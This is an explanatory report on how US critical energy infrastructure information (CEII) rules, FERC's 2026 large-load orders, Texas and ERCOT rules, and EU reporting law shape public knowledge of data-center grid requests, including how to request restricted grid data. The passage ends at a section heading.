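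This newer definition does not exclude general locations. Electricity trade associations asked FERC whether it would therefore protect names and locations. In Order No. 833, *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), FERC answered that the name or location of infrastructure is generally not CEII. A company can still ask FERC to protect a name or location that the public doesn't know, but it has to justify the request. FERC gave the example of a spare transformer in storage, which may be hidden, unlike a working transformer.

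A developer could try to use this exception to withhold an end user's name, arguing that identifying a famous AI company would make its substation a more tempting target. That argument is weak, though not absurd, because FERC was discussing the names of facilities, not of the businesses that buy power from them, and a company's name contains no information about how to disable a transformer.

A more natural route is 18 CFR 388.112, which once also covered CEII but now covers only "privileged" material. Anyone who files a document with FERC can request privileged treatment for commercial secrets and other information exempt from FOIA. Whether filers label material CEII or privileged, they must also supply a public version with the protected parts redacted, as far as practicable.

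### From the 2001 attacks to a federal ban on disclosure

Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, FERC removed documents likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure from its public files and told people to request them under FOIA. But FOIA generally exempted such material, so engineers, landowners and researchers with good reasons to see it had no dependable way to get it. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) created a separate request procedure for them. According to FERC, a 2006 order narrowed the definition of critical energy infrastructure information to specific engineering, vulnerability and design information and clarified which location details it covered.

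Congress wrote CEII into law in December 2015 as part of the FAST Act, which mainly dealt with transportation. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* describes the provisions as both a vindication and a rebuke of Jon Wellinghoff, a former FERC chairman who had campaigned to publicize the grid's vulnerability to sabotage. The law addressed the danger he had warned about, but it also required sanctions for FERC commissioners and staff who knowingly disclose CEII without authorization. FERC implemented the law a year later through Order No. 833.

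The 2015 law made the CEII label much more powerful by exempting CEII from FOIA and forbidding state, local and tribal authorities to release it under their own records laws. Previously, FERC had asked state employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, which a state's records law might have overridden. FERC reads the ban as also covering the "instrumentalities" of states, which probably include many publicly owned utilities. The law does not permit anyone to withhold CEII from Congress or the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

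The ban has a large gap because it covers only information that a federal agency has created or received. Six grid operators and eight utilities complained about this in June 2026, in ISO-NE's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). One of the utilities was Tucson Electric Power, which will supply Project Blue. Grid operators, utilities and developers constantly exchange planning data that FERC would label CEII if someone filed it there. Engineers call this data CEII anyway, but its protection comes from contracts and the operators' own rules. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has written its own definition of CEII for this purpose.

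Someone who requests a developer's substation drawing and is told it's CEII can ask whether FERC or the Energy Department ever received the drawing. If neither did, the federal ban probably doesn't apply, although the state may have its own security exemption.

### Why five years can last longer

A CEII designation lasts up to five years, and the agency that made it can renew it. The agency must remove the designation sooner if disclosing the information could no longer help someone damage the grid.

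After the five years end, FERC continues to treat the document as non-public until its CEII Coordinator, the official who rules on designations and requests, decides to remove the designation. The company that submitted the document gets at least five business days to comment before the removal, and it can appeal. A transmission study designated in 2021 will therefore probably not appear online in 2026. FERC's rules set no time limit for privileged material.

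FERC also leaves most labels unchecked. In Order No. 833, it reported receiving more than 7,000 documents a year as CEII and about 200 requests to see such material. FERC treats a document as CEII once the submitter has labeled it and justified the label, but normally doesn't decide whether the label is correct until somebody requests the document. One commenter wanted the public to be able to demand a ruling when a document is filed. FERC refused because checking every submission would take too much staff time and people could already file a CEII or FOIA request.

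Anyone denied such a request has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's General Counsel, who has another 20 to decide and can extend that deadline. The requester can then go to federal district court. The judge must examine the disputed documents in private and decide whether they were properly designated, so the requester's case does not rest entirely on arguments made without seeing them. An outsider in Louisiana would have been worse off, having to argue for unsealing passages with no guarantee that a judge would read them.

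### How to request CEII

Some people can get CEII without the full application. Federal employees can get it for their work by signing an acknowledgement. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps if they prove they own the land. Participants in a FERC case can ask the company that filed a document for the complete version. The company must provide it within five business days of receiving a signed protective agreement, but if anyone objects, it must wait for an order from FERC or the presiding official.

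Everyone else applies to the CEII Coordinator under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020). A university researcher who wanted to study data centers' effects on the Virginia grid, for example, would submit:

- her name, any other names she has used and when, her title and contact details, and those of anyone she represents;
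- a statement of need;
- a signed NDA;
- a signed statement that the application is accurate.

The statement of need is the hard part. The researcher has to explain how much her work depends on the information, why she can't do the work without it, whether other sources would do, and how long she needs it. She must also identify any legal proceeding she needs it for and say whether the request is urgent. FERC (2020) estimated that the whole form takes 20 minutes on average, which seems low for an application that a utility may oppose.

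The Coordinator can also ask for a date and place of birth, case by case. FERC used to require both from every applicant, along with a Social Security number, but it no longer asks for the number.

The Coordinator first decides whether the information is CEII, then weighs the researcher's need against the information's sensitivity. The utility that submitted the file gets at least five business days to comment, and at least five business days' notice before any release. The Coordinator tries to answer within FOIA's limit of 20 working days. If the Coordinator denies the request, an appeal that uses all the time allowed would bring the total to 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, before any extension or lawsuit. Once FERC has verified a requester, the verification covers further requests until the end of the calendar year.

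FERC's regulation has no separate procedure for foreign requesters and no citizenship test. But staff check whether an applicant poses a security risk, and the question about birthplace suggests that nationality could matter. The 2015 law requires FERC and the Energy Department to develop protocols for sharing CEII with authorities in Canada and Mexico, and it mentions no other countries. A foreign inspector could apply the same way as the Virginia researcher, but FERC would have wide discretion to refuse and might reasonably doubt that it could enforce an NDA abroad.

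The best clue to how often FERC grants requests for restricted grid data is a 2026 petition from grid operators, who complained that FERC had summarily dismissed some of their objections to requests they considered poorly justified. FERC therefore seems willing to overrule the industry at least sometimes, though a few complaints can't establish what share of requests it grants. The petitioners want FERC to require people to apply to the operators first, with FERC acting more like an appeals body.

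Grid operators handle far more requests for this data than FERC does. New York's operator alone has processed between 1,421 and 2,461 a year recently, mainly from companies seeking new connections to the grid. So a developer planning a power plant gets the data routinely, while a researcher with no project has to make a special case for access.

### What the NDA allows

Under the general agreement in FERC's *Step 1*, a successful applicant may discuss CEII only with people FERC has approved to receive the identical material. She may use it to advise others if she does not disclose the CEII itself. She must store it securely, report any breach within two business days, and return or destroy it within 15 days if the Coordinator asks in writing. She must also keep it secret after the CEII designation expires. FERC can audit her compliance, and violations can bring fines of up to $25,000 a day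 and a ban on appearing before FERC.

She may also use the material only for the purpose she gave in her application. A researcher who obtained a grid model to study blackouts would have to ask FERC again before searching it for undeclared data centers.

Journalists sign a different agreement, under which they are "strongly encouraged" to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing a story based on CEII. The lawyers cannot veto the story, but a journalist who misjudges what may be published could face civil or criminal penalties.

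### A one-gigawatt campus in a planning model

The most useful CEII for someone looking for large loads is the power-flow model, also called a base case. It describes the grid at one moment, such as a hot afternoon in summer 2029. It lists the points where lines meet, the power each generator produces, the power customers draw at each point, and the electrical properties and limits of every line. Software uses this data to calculate how much power flows along each line. Transmission companies send such models to FERC every year as Part 2 of Form 715, their annual planning report. Part 3 contains maps and diagrams, and Part 6 contains an evaluation of how well the system would perform. In their petition, the grid operators treat all three parts as highly confidential.

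A campus that needs 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) appears in the model as a number attached to a substation. The power arriving at any point in the network must equal the power leaving or being used there, so if the substation has no generator, the lines must bring in 1,000 MW.

Suppose two identical lines feed the substation and each can carry 800 MW. Each normally carries about 500 MW. If one fails, the other would have to carry the full 1,000 MW, which is 200 MW too much, so the planners propose a third line. If any one of the three lines fails, the other two can carry 1,600 MW. If two fail, the campus would still be 200 MW short.

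This calculation also shows why FERC restricts the models. An attacker could use it, as planners do, to find out which failures the grid can't survive. On a real grid with thousands of substations, the dangerous combinations of failures would be much harder to guess from a map.

However, the model gives less information on the five facts about a data center than readers might expect from its secrecy. The table compares the model with PJM's public slides, using EKPC's Mason County request and Dominion's Simms substation in King George County as examples.

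| Fact | Planning model, read under an NDA | PJM's public slides |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Megawatts at a substation in the year modeled | 2,200 MW in four steps for Mason County; 296 MW for Simms |
| Place | The exact electrical connection, with the limits of nearby lines | The county, and for Mason County the approximate lengths of new lines and the substations they start from |
| Start date | Roughly, from the first model that includes the load | December 2026 for Mason County's first 110 MW; December 1, 2029 for Simms |
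| Purpose | Usually not given, though a steady 1,000 MW load has few other explanations | "Data center" for Simms; not given for Mason County |
| End user | Not needed for the calculation | Not given |

The public slides are at least as informative as the model on everything except the exact connection. They can give a better idea of the campus's final size, because a model of summer 2029 based on the Mason County schedule would show only 850 MW, well under half of the eventual total.

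The model's main advantage is that it can include loads that never appear on a slide because existing lines can serve them. A reader with models from two successive years could compare demand at each substation and look for large jumps.

Even that search would miss some projects, because planners may leave out a customer that has not signed a contract, much as EKPC left data centers out of its load forecast. A substation's total can also combine several customers, and a jump of 300 MW might come from a steel mill rather than a data center. A reader could use the model to find leads but would still need land records or zoning papers to identify each one.

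Publishing such a lead would be risky if it came only from the model. The reader clearly could not publish the model, the line limits or the results of simulated failures. It is less clear whether the reader could publish a sentence such as "a 1,000 MW load is planned in this county." A general location is not normally CEII, but the megawatt figure came from a protected file, and the NDA covers any derivative that discloses the protected contents. The safest course is to cite a public source for the same facts or to ask the Coordinator.

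PJM's slides are a good partial substitute for the models, and anyone can quote them. They are awkward to search, but that could change if grid operators publish more under FERC's June 2026 orders on large loads.

### Whether companies label too much as CEII

Complaints about overuse are at least a decade old. When FERC was writing Order No. 833, the power trader Powerex warned of a tendency to over-designate information and argued that parties to FERC cases needed transparency to defend their interests. Two other commenters asked for more detailed criteria to prevent this. FERC decided its existing definitions were clear enough.

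FERC nevertheless admits that some companies misuse the label. In its *CEII Filing Guide*, it refers to a "continuing concern for CEII filing abuses" and threatens to reject applications from companies that knowingly mislabel information, but it doesn't give the number of abuses. Since FERC reviews few labels unless someone requests the documents, it probably doesn't know how many are wrong. Companies have a reason to label too much, because an engineer who discloses the wrong diagram could cause real harm, while an unchallenged label has little downside for them.

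ISO-NE and the other grid operators in its petition say that CEII gets little more protection than ordinary confidential information but carries heavier penalties for a leak. As a result, they say, companies sometimes label information "confidential" when it should be labeled CEII. The public can't read it under either label, so the number of CEII labels would be a poor measure of how much grid data is secret.

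There are strong security reasons to protect detailed grid models. In 2022 hackers broke into Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works for many utilities, and exposed transmission data and model files from various projects. A grid model also describes neighboring utilities' equipment, so a thief can steal that information from whichever company has the weakest security. The petitioners want FERC to require uniform security standards for everyone who receives such data. This seems sensible and need not reduce the number of people who can apply for access.

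The petitioners also argue that disclosures that seem harmless individually can become dangerous when combined, especially with AI tools. There is some truth in this, since a map, a load figure and a line's capacity reveal more together than separately. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any fact about the grid, because almost any fact could be useful in combination with enough others. Trade associations made a version of this argument in 2016, when they asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards was CEII. FERC refused because the presumption could lead to protecting all infrastructure information, "whether critical or not".

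The case for secrecy is much weaker for a single data center than for a model of the whole grid. The campus and its substation will be visible from the road, and PJM has published the size and county of many such loads. When a document mixes critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) with other information, the law requires agencies to separate the two wherever feasible. A utility could redact line limits and failure studies and still release the customer's megawatts and start date.

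In Mason County, Beaver Dam, Tucson and Louisiana, CEII also mattered less than NDAs, state records exemptions and commercial confidentiality, which hid the names and most of the numbers. Narrowing the definition of CEII would have done little to identify Meta sooner.

The public upgrade lists are more at risk from a broader definition. The petitioners do not ask FERC for one, and they acknowledge that researchers need timely access, but they cite ERCOT as a possible model. ERCOT must take down information it considers a high security risk, even when its own rules would otherwise require posting it. If FERC gave PJM a similar power, PJM could remove details like the line lengths and substation names that helped locate the Mason County campus.

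## What grid operators must publish about large loads in 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal rule required grid operators to publish a list of large-load power requests. PJM's committee slides come closest to such a list, but readers have to search them meeting by meeting. On June 18, 2026, FERC took a step toward a more usable list by issuing orders to six grid operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*.

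FERC calls these "show cause" orders. It told each operator that its tariff, the rulebook of prices and terms for using the grid, appeared unfair to customers, and that the operator had to defend the tariff or explain how it would fix it. The new public list is still only a proposal because the orders do not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out.

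### The list FERC outlined

FERC was mainly concerned with cost. When a data center needs a new transmission line, other customers may pay part of the bill, and state regulators cannot prevent this if they don't know which lines serve data centers. FERC cited an Iowa regulator who said states "can't assign the cost to the causer" if they can't see what drives the cost.

In its order to PJM, FERC described "robust, accurate, and systematic" data in one place on PJM's website, which users could search and filter. PJM would regularly update three kinds of information:

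- the total proposed large load, for the whole region and for each pricing zone, which is usually one utility's territory;
- the planned upgrades needed for each service request, by type of equipment, such as a new substation or a new high-voltage line;
- the estimated cost of those upgrades.

In all six orders, FERC raises the same concern and suggests a consolidated, searchable source, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC presses grid operators on data center large load interconnections* (2026).

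FERC's legal authority helps explain why the list covers equipment rather than customers. States set the prices that homes and businesses pay, while FERC regulates transmission rates. The cost of a new line affects those rates, so publishing it is easier for FERC to justify than publishing a tenant's name.

Ohio's consumer advocate told FERC that consumers have "a right to know which entities are seeking large-load interconnections". FERC cited this comment to support publishing cost data but did not propose naming the entities. It also told PJM to look for ways to address confidentiality concerns without giving up necessary transparency.

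| Fact | What the proposed list would show |
|---|---|
| Size | Totals for the region and each zone, but not necessarily the megawatts of each request |
| Place | The zone, and possibly more if PJM names the substation or line |
| Start date | Not required |
| Purpose | A large industrial or commercial load, but not whether it is a data center |
| End user | Not required |

The list alone might not fully reveal any of the five facts about a project. It would be more useful as an index to what PJM already publishes, because it would show which transmission projects serve large loads and which result from the same request.

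### What the list would leave out

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes data centers that connect through a power plant's own link to the grid, which FERC is addressing in a separate PJM case. A company could therefore stay off this list by building its campus beside a power plant.

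The itemized part of the list would cover only upgrades from utilities' local planning. FERC left out regional projects because other requirements already apply to them. A campus that existing lines can serve would count toward the total but have no upgrade to list, so readers could not identify it within the total.

East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which received the Mason County request, does not have to respond to the order because FERC has only limited authority over cooperatives like it. PJM must answer for the cooperative's part of the tariff, so a request like Mason County's could still appear on the list, but the order doesn't settle this.

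Older projects may be missing too. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, stressed that the reforms are "prospective" and will not disrupt deals already under negotiation, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*. Protecting contract terms makes sense because companies have already planned around them. The case for leaving existing requests off a public list is weaker, because listing them would not change the deals.

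### When a total gives away a project

How well publishing only totals protects customers depends on how many customers each total covers. If PJM had published monthly totals in early 2025, and the figure for East Kentucky Power Cooperative's zone had risen from zero to 2,200 MW, readers would have known the size of the new request, just as they did from the cooperative's slide.

The same method would rarely work in Dominion's part of Virginia, where the utility reported about 70,000 MW of requests in February 2026. A new 300 MW campus would raise that total by 0.4%, and a withdrawal elsewhere in the zone could cancel out the increase.

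PJM could protect customers in small zones by combining those zones or updating their totals less often. Either change would also make the data less useful to the people there, who may be more affected by a single campus than people in a region with dozens.

Totals can also overstate demand, because they include duplicate requests and projects that nobody will build. According to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the US Energy Department told FERC in an October filing that it would be useful to "continuously track" whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled. The department wanted the right customers to pay for new power plants. PJM could also use these records to remove canceled projects from its totals. If it published the records, readers could follow a project's progress without knowing its owner.

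### What applicants would tell only the grid operator

FERC also suggested that PJM require applicants to describe the load's characteristics and disclose any "substantially similar" pending requests for the same large-load customer. This would help PJM avoid planning two substations for a company that intends to build only one campus. FERC did not propose that PJM publish this information.

This information might not identify the end user even to PJM. The applicant for transmission service is often a utility acting on the data center's behalf, and the utility's own customer may be a developer or a shell company. If Meta used one LLC for a request in Ohio and another for a similar request in Indiana, the two LLCs might claim to be separate customers. PJM could prevent this by requiring applicants to disclose requests by their parent companies and affiliates. But that would not help when a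 developer has yet to find a tenant.

FERC is concerned that PJM's tariff does not require hourly forecasts of a large load's demand or live measurements of its power use. With this data, PJM could see when a campus's computers started up and how heavily the campus was drawing power. The data would be far more informative than the original request, as are the annual reports on Meta's power use that Entergy must give Louisiana regulators.

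In January 2026, FERC accepted rules from Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States. The rules require companies registering large loads to supply real-time data and make it possible to disconnect the load remotely. Their purpose is to keep the grid stable, so the data goes to the people who run it.

### Agreements that name the customer

FERC records sometimes identify companies that a public list of upgrades would not. Utilities file some of their large-customer agreements with FERC, and disputes over these agreements produce more filings. Based on such filings, Utility Dive reported in August 2026 that Microsoft was in a dispute over the terms for serving its planned data centers. The PJM order mentions a construction agreement between the utility AES Ohio and Amazon.

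These agreements don't always name the end user. In March 2026, FERC approved five agreements between the Chicago-area utility Commonwealth Edison and data center developers, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A developer's name is still a useful lead, since the developer's other projects may reveal which companies usually rent from it.

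FERC's plan to protect other customers could make this source less informative. FERC wants PJM to have a standard cost recovery agreement that requires a customer to cover the cost of its upgrades even if it uses less power than expected. Companies generally don't have to file individual agreements with FERC if they follow an approved standard form, although they list them in quarterly reports. Like the standard rates that Martin and Peskoe recommend, standard agreements would probably mean fewer detailed filings about particular data centers.

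### What the six operators proposed in November

The operators originally had until August 17 to respond, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC later extended the deadline to November 16 for five of them and November 20 for SPP. All six proposed new rules rather than just defending their old ones, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that gives the dates and docket numbers.

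| Operator | Main area | Filed in November 2026 | FERC docket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO New England | New England | November 13 | ER27-484 |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest | November 16 | ER27-531 |
| MISO | Midwest and parts of the South | November 16 | ER27-526 |
| CAISO | Most of California | November 16 | ER27-532 |
| NYISO | New York | November 16 | ER27-517 |
| SPP | Central states | November 18 and 19 | ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578 |

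PJM's Fast Energization plan would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the expected interconnection time from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), an article on the operator's news site, promises states "transparent access" to the cost of upgrades that data centers cause, and promises utilities "clear insight." FERC had described a public website, so it matters whether residents would get the same access as regulators. The article doesn't mention customers' names.

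The other operators focused on flexible power use, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). An operator could fully meet FERC's request for cost transparency without identifying any end users.

Gayed reports that MISO proposed charging a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and making customers pay for upgrades even if they never build the site. These terms should discourage some speculative requests, which would bring the published totals closer to what companies intend to build. But the fee is small compared with the cost of a large campus, so a serious developer could still afford to apply in several places.

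None of the November proposals was in force by the end of that month, so the operators' existing tariffs still applied. PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments and to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Approval isn't certain. On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for large loads, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). That plan dealt with cutting off power to data centers rather than publishing information about them, so its rejection is weak evidence of whether FERC will approve a public list.

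### Texas: disclosure to the utility, totals for the public

FERC's orders do not apply to ERCOT, because most of the Texas grid operates separately from the rest of the country and outside FERC's control over rates. Texas enacted its own law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They must also disclose their on-site backup generators.

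ERCOT proposed a similar disclosure rule in March 2026 as part of "Batch Zero", its plan to study many large loads together instead of one at a time. FERC cited that proposal when it suggested that PJM ask applicants about duplicate requests. In both places, the answers would help planners but would not reveal to the public who is applying.

ERCOT's market rules also restrict the release of "Protected Information", a category for confidential data that companies submit. The public mostly gets totals. These can give more detail about what the projects are for than the list FERC outlined for PJM, which would not have to separate data centers from factories. Data centers make up most of the projects in the Texas queue.

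The total size of that queue is much less useful for predicting what companies will build. In March 2026 it was nearly five times ERCOT's record demand of about 85,500 MW, set in August 2023. A reader forecasting Texas's computing capacity would have to guess how much of the queue is real.

Studying requests in batches could also make individual projects harder to identify. If five campuses together require one new line, the line's location and cost reflect the group rather than any one campus. PJM's plan to study power plants and large loads together could cause the same problem. In its outline, FERC asks PJM to match upgrades to each service request. That would help, though PJM would need a rule for upgrades that several requests share.

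### How far one published upgrade narrows the search

If PJM adopted FERC's list, an entry for a request in Virginia might show readers a new 230-kilovolt substation, two new lines to supply it, and an estimated cost of $60 million. They could also find the substation's name and approximate location in PJM's slides.

The definition of a large load sets a minimum size of 50 MW. The lines suggest a maximum. The power that a three-phase line can carry is roughly 1.73 times its voltage times its current. If each line can carry 2,000 amperes, a plausible figure for this voltage, the calculation is:

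1.73 × 230 kilovolts × 2,000 amperes ≈ 800,000 kilowatts, or 800 MW

The second line is a backup, so it doesn't add another 800 MW. The project therefore needs between 50 and 800 MW, a range too wide to show whether it is a modest data center or a very large one.

The connection cost doesn't narrow the range of possible campus sizes much. In Mason County, the estimated transmission cost was $566.35 million for 2,200 MW, or about $257,000 per megawatt. At that rate, $60 million would connect a campus of about 230 MW. But Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of growth in Dominion's zone had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or $1.2 million per megawatt. At that rate, the hypothetical campus would be only 50 MW. The Mason County rate is probably a better comparison, because the PJM figure includes investment far beyond the campuses'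 own connections. Even so, the cost depends heavily on line length and existing equipment.

The location is much more useful because developers usually want the substation on or near the campus. A two-mile radius around the substation covers about 12.6 square miles, or 8,000 acres, and a 500-acre campus would take up about a sixteenth of that. County records could show which large properties in that area have recently changed hands or have rezoning applications. In a rural county this might leave only one or two candidates, although a purchase option may not appear in the land records until the sale goes through.

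However, a new campus can overload a line many miles away, and the stronger wires needed there would count as an upgrade for the same request. A reader who searched near that line would look in the wrong place. A new substation is usually a better guide to the campus's location than work on an existing line, but it may serve more than one customer.

The best next step is to find the slide in which the utility first described the need. PJM's committee for projects at 230 kilovolts and above would review this project, while a regional subcommittee handles lower voltages. If the slide is as detailed as Dominion's slide for the Simms substation, it will give the exact megawatts, the requested service date and the fact that the customer is a data center. The reader would then know four of the five facts from public documents.

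Finding the end user would require searching other records. Property records might identify an LLC, and the LLC's registrations might identify a parent company, as J5's did in Piqua.

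## The European Union: compulsory reporting with single sites kept confidential

Data-center operators in the European Union must report to a central database many of the facts that American researchers piece together from grid slides, deeds and company registrations. But the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. The database covers only data centers that are already running, so those still waiting for a grid connection don't appear in it.

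### What operators report each year

The duty to report comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, which each EU member country carries out through its own legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which applies directly in every member country. The regulation covers data centers whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, about a hundredth of the 50 MW threshold that FERC suggested for large loads.

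Operators first had to report by September 15, 2024, and now report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year. Besides the facts in the table below, they give the site's floor area, water use, renewable energy and computing capacity. National authorities can read the reports from their own country, and the Commission can read them all.

| Fact | What operators report | What the public can see |
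|---|---|---|
| Size | Installed computing power and yearly energy use | National and EU totals, and the number of sites in each size category |
| Place | Municipality | Country |
| Start date | Month and year the site opened | Nothing |
| Purpose | Type of data center, such as one that rents space to other companies | Average efficiency for each type |
| End user | Owner and operator, but not tenants | Nothing |

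Even officials may not learn the end user from these reports. A company that rents space to others can collect its tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system. The regulation requires the owner's name but not its parent company's, so an unfamiliar company could appear in the reports, as Balloonist LLC does in Wisconsin's records.

Installed power is a better guide to the size of an AI site than the computing-capacity figure. Operators calculate computing capacity with a server benchmark called SERT, which the trade group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) pointed out does not capture accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing.

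### How the confidentiality clause got into the rule

The European Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided for publishing totals but had no confidentiality clause and did not address requests for a single site's data (*Commission Delegated Regulation on the first phase of the establishment*, 2023). In January 2024 DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed a paragraph requiring the Commission and member countries to keep everything operators reported confidential. Microsoft proposed the same paragraph, and the final text included it almost word for word, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), a report for Investigate Europe, a team of journalists.

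The resulting clause, Article 5(5), classifies all data on individual sites as commercially confidential under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information. DIGITALEUROPE wanted this protection because it expected competitors and campaign groups to request the stored data. It also asked for the data to be deleted within two years, but the Commission did not adopt that proposal.

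The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The December draft only partly supports this, because it limited what the database would publish but did not bar authorities from answering requests.

DIGITALEUROPE argued that competitors could use the number of server racks to work out a company's hardware and services, and that electricity and traffic figures could help attackers choose targets. The first argument reasonably supports protecting details about the servers, but it hardly justifies hiding the municipality or the operator's name, which the clause also covers.

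The clause fits awkwardly with the directive it is meant to carry out, which tells member countries to make operators publish information about each site, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. The industry association EUDCA concludes that what the public can learn about a single site depends on how each country put the directive into its own law. Article 5(5) binds the Commission and national authorities, so it does not stop operators from publishing their own figures. But Schmidt and Joyner found that a senior Commission official reminded national authorities in early 2025 that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the data on individual sites.

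### Most operators had not reported

According to EU figures that Schmidt and Joyner cite, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. In October, Hale's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (2026) indicated that most operators were still not disclosing their water and electricity use.

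People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. That fear has some support, since Uptime Institute (2026), a data center research and certification company, says many operators left out some or all of the required data over confidentiality concerns. But most operators failed to report even with the confidentiality clause in place. Penalties for not reporting would address the problem more directly than secrecy does.

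The gaps also make the published totals harder to interpret. Suppose a small country's total rises from 40 MW at 12 sites to 190 MW at 13. The increase might point to one 150 MW data center, much as a jump in a small PJM zone could reveal a single request, but readers couldn't tell whether the site was new or had been running for years before its operator first reported. The regulation withholds average efficiency figures for any category with fewer than three sites in a country, but sets no such minimum for the country's total power.

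### Public labels from 2027

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the confidentiality clause, according to *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law* (Pacheco, 2026). The Commission instead proposed a limited exception. On September 21 it put forward a rating scheme, which ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) describes as a way to make energy and water use more transparent.

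Each reporting data center would receive a public label with grades from A to G, like the labels on household appliances. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had two months to examine the proposal before it could take effect, The Brussels Times reported in *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). In *Write to MEPs* (2026), the campaign group WeMove urged members of Parliament to object by November 9 because Article 5(5) would still keep sites' environmental impact confidential.

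The labels would make it easier to list data centers. Under the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), each label would show the site's name, operator, location, opening month and size category, but not how much electricity it uses. The energy grade depends on the ratio of total energy to the energy that reaches the computers, so a small site and a huge one could both get an A.

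The size category would reveal little about the largest sites, because the top category covers everything above 10 MW. An 11 MW data center would be in the same category as Meta's Louisiana campus, which is about 200 times larger. The draft also replaces the municipality with a statistical region that typically has 150,000 to 800,000 residents. Operators would use this region in their reports too, so even officials would get a less precise location than they do now.

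The European Commission's draft regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would exempt data centers that exclusively support defense and civil protection. It would let operators voluntarily report a site before it opens, with estimates of its performance after two years. This could make some future data centers public, but a developer that wants secrecy has no reason to report early.

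### A Dutch grid request that became public in court

The EU scheme does not cover requests for grid connections. One such request in the Netherlands became public because the grid operator refused it. In 2026 the Australian developer Goodman sued TenneT, the Dutch national grid operator, over a connection of 70 megavolt-amperes, enough for a load of up to about 70 MW. *What a Dutch Lawsuit Reveals About Challenging Data Center Secrecy in Europe* (van Veen, Maslyka and Cath, 2026) reports that the grid was full and would remain so until at least 2033. Goodman asked a civil court to order the connection anyway and to make TenneT pay half a million euros for each day it failed to comply.

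The public can therefore learn the request's size, province, purpose and developer, though the developer may not be the end user. Few requests are likely to become public this way. Van Veen and colleagues, whose organizations intervened on TenneT's side, know of no other developer in Europe that has sued a national grid operator for a connection.

They also estimate, from public information about a similar data center, that one of this size could use as much electricity as 70% of Amsterdam's households. So figures for a single Dutch site are sometimes available locally, even though the EU database keeps them confidential.

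### The right to environmental information

Anyone can ask a European public authority for environmental information it holds, regardless of their nationality, where they live or why they want it. This right comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, and from Directive 2003/4/EC, which implements the treaty in EU countries. The authority normally has one month to answer, or two if the request is large or complicated.

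The directive's definition of environmental information includes energy and emissions that affect air, water or land. An authority may refuse a request in order to protect commercial confidentiality, but it must read that exception narrowly and weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. It cannot use this exception to withhold information on emissions into the environment.

In *Stichting Natuur en Milieu* (2010), a Dutch case about pesticide residues on lettuce, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case, even where legislation lays down general criteria. A clause that declares every site's data confidential in advance is hard to reconcile with that ruling. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should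 decide case by case what deserves protection.

The Commission could reply that Article 5(5) only classifies the data as commercial and leaves the weighing in place, since the article cites the part of the directive that requires weighing. That reading would probably make the clause lawful, but authorities could not then refuse requests automatically. The Commission official's email to national authorities suggests that the Commission expected automatic refusals.

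### Would electricity and generator data qualify?

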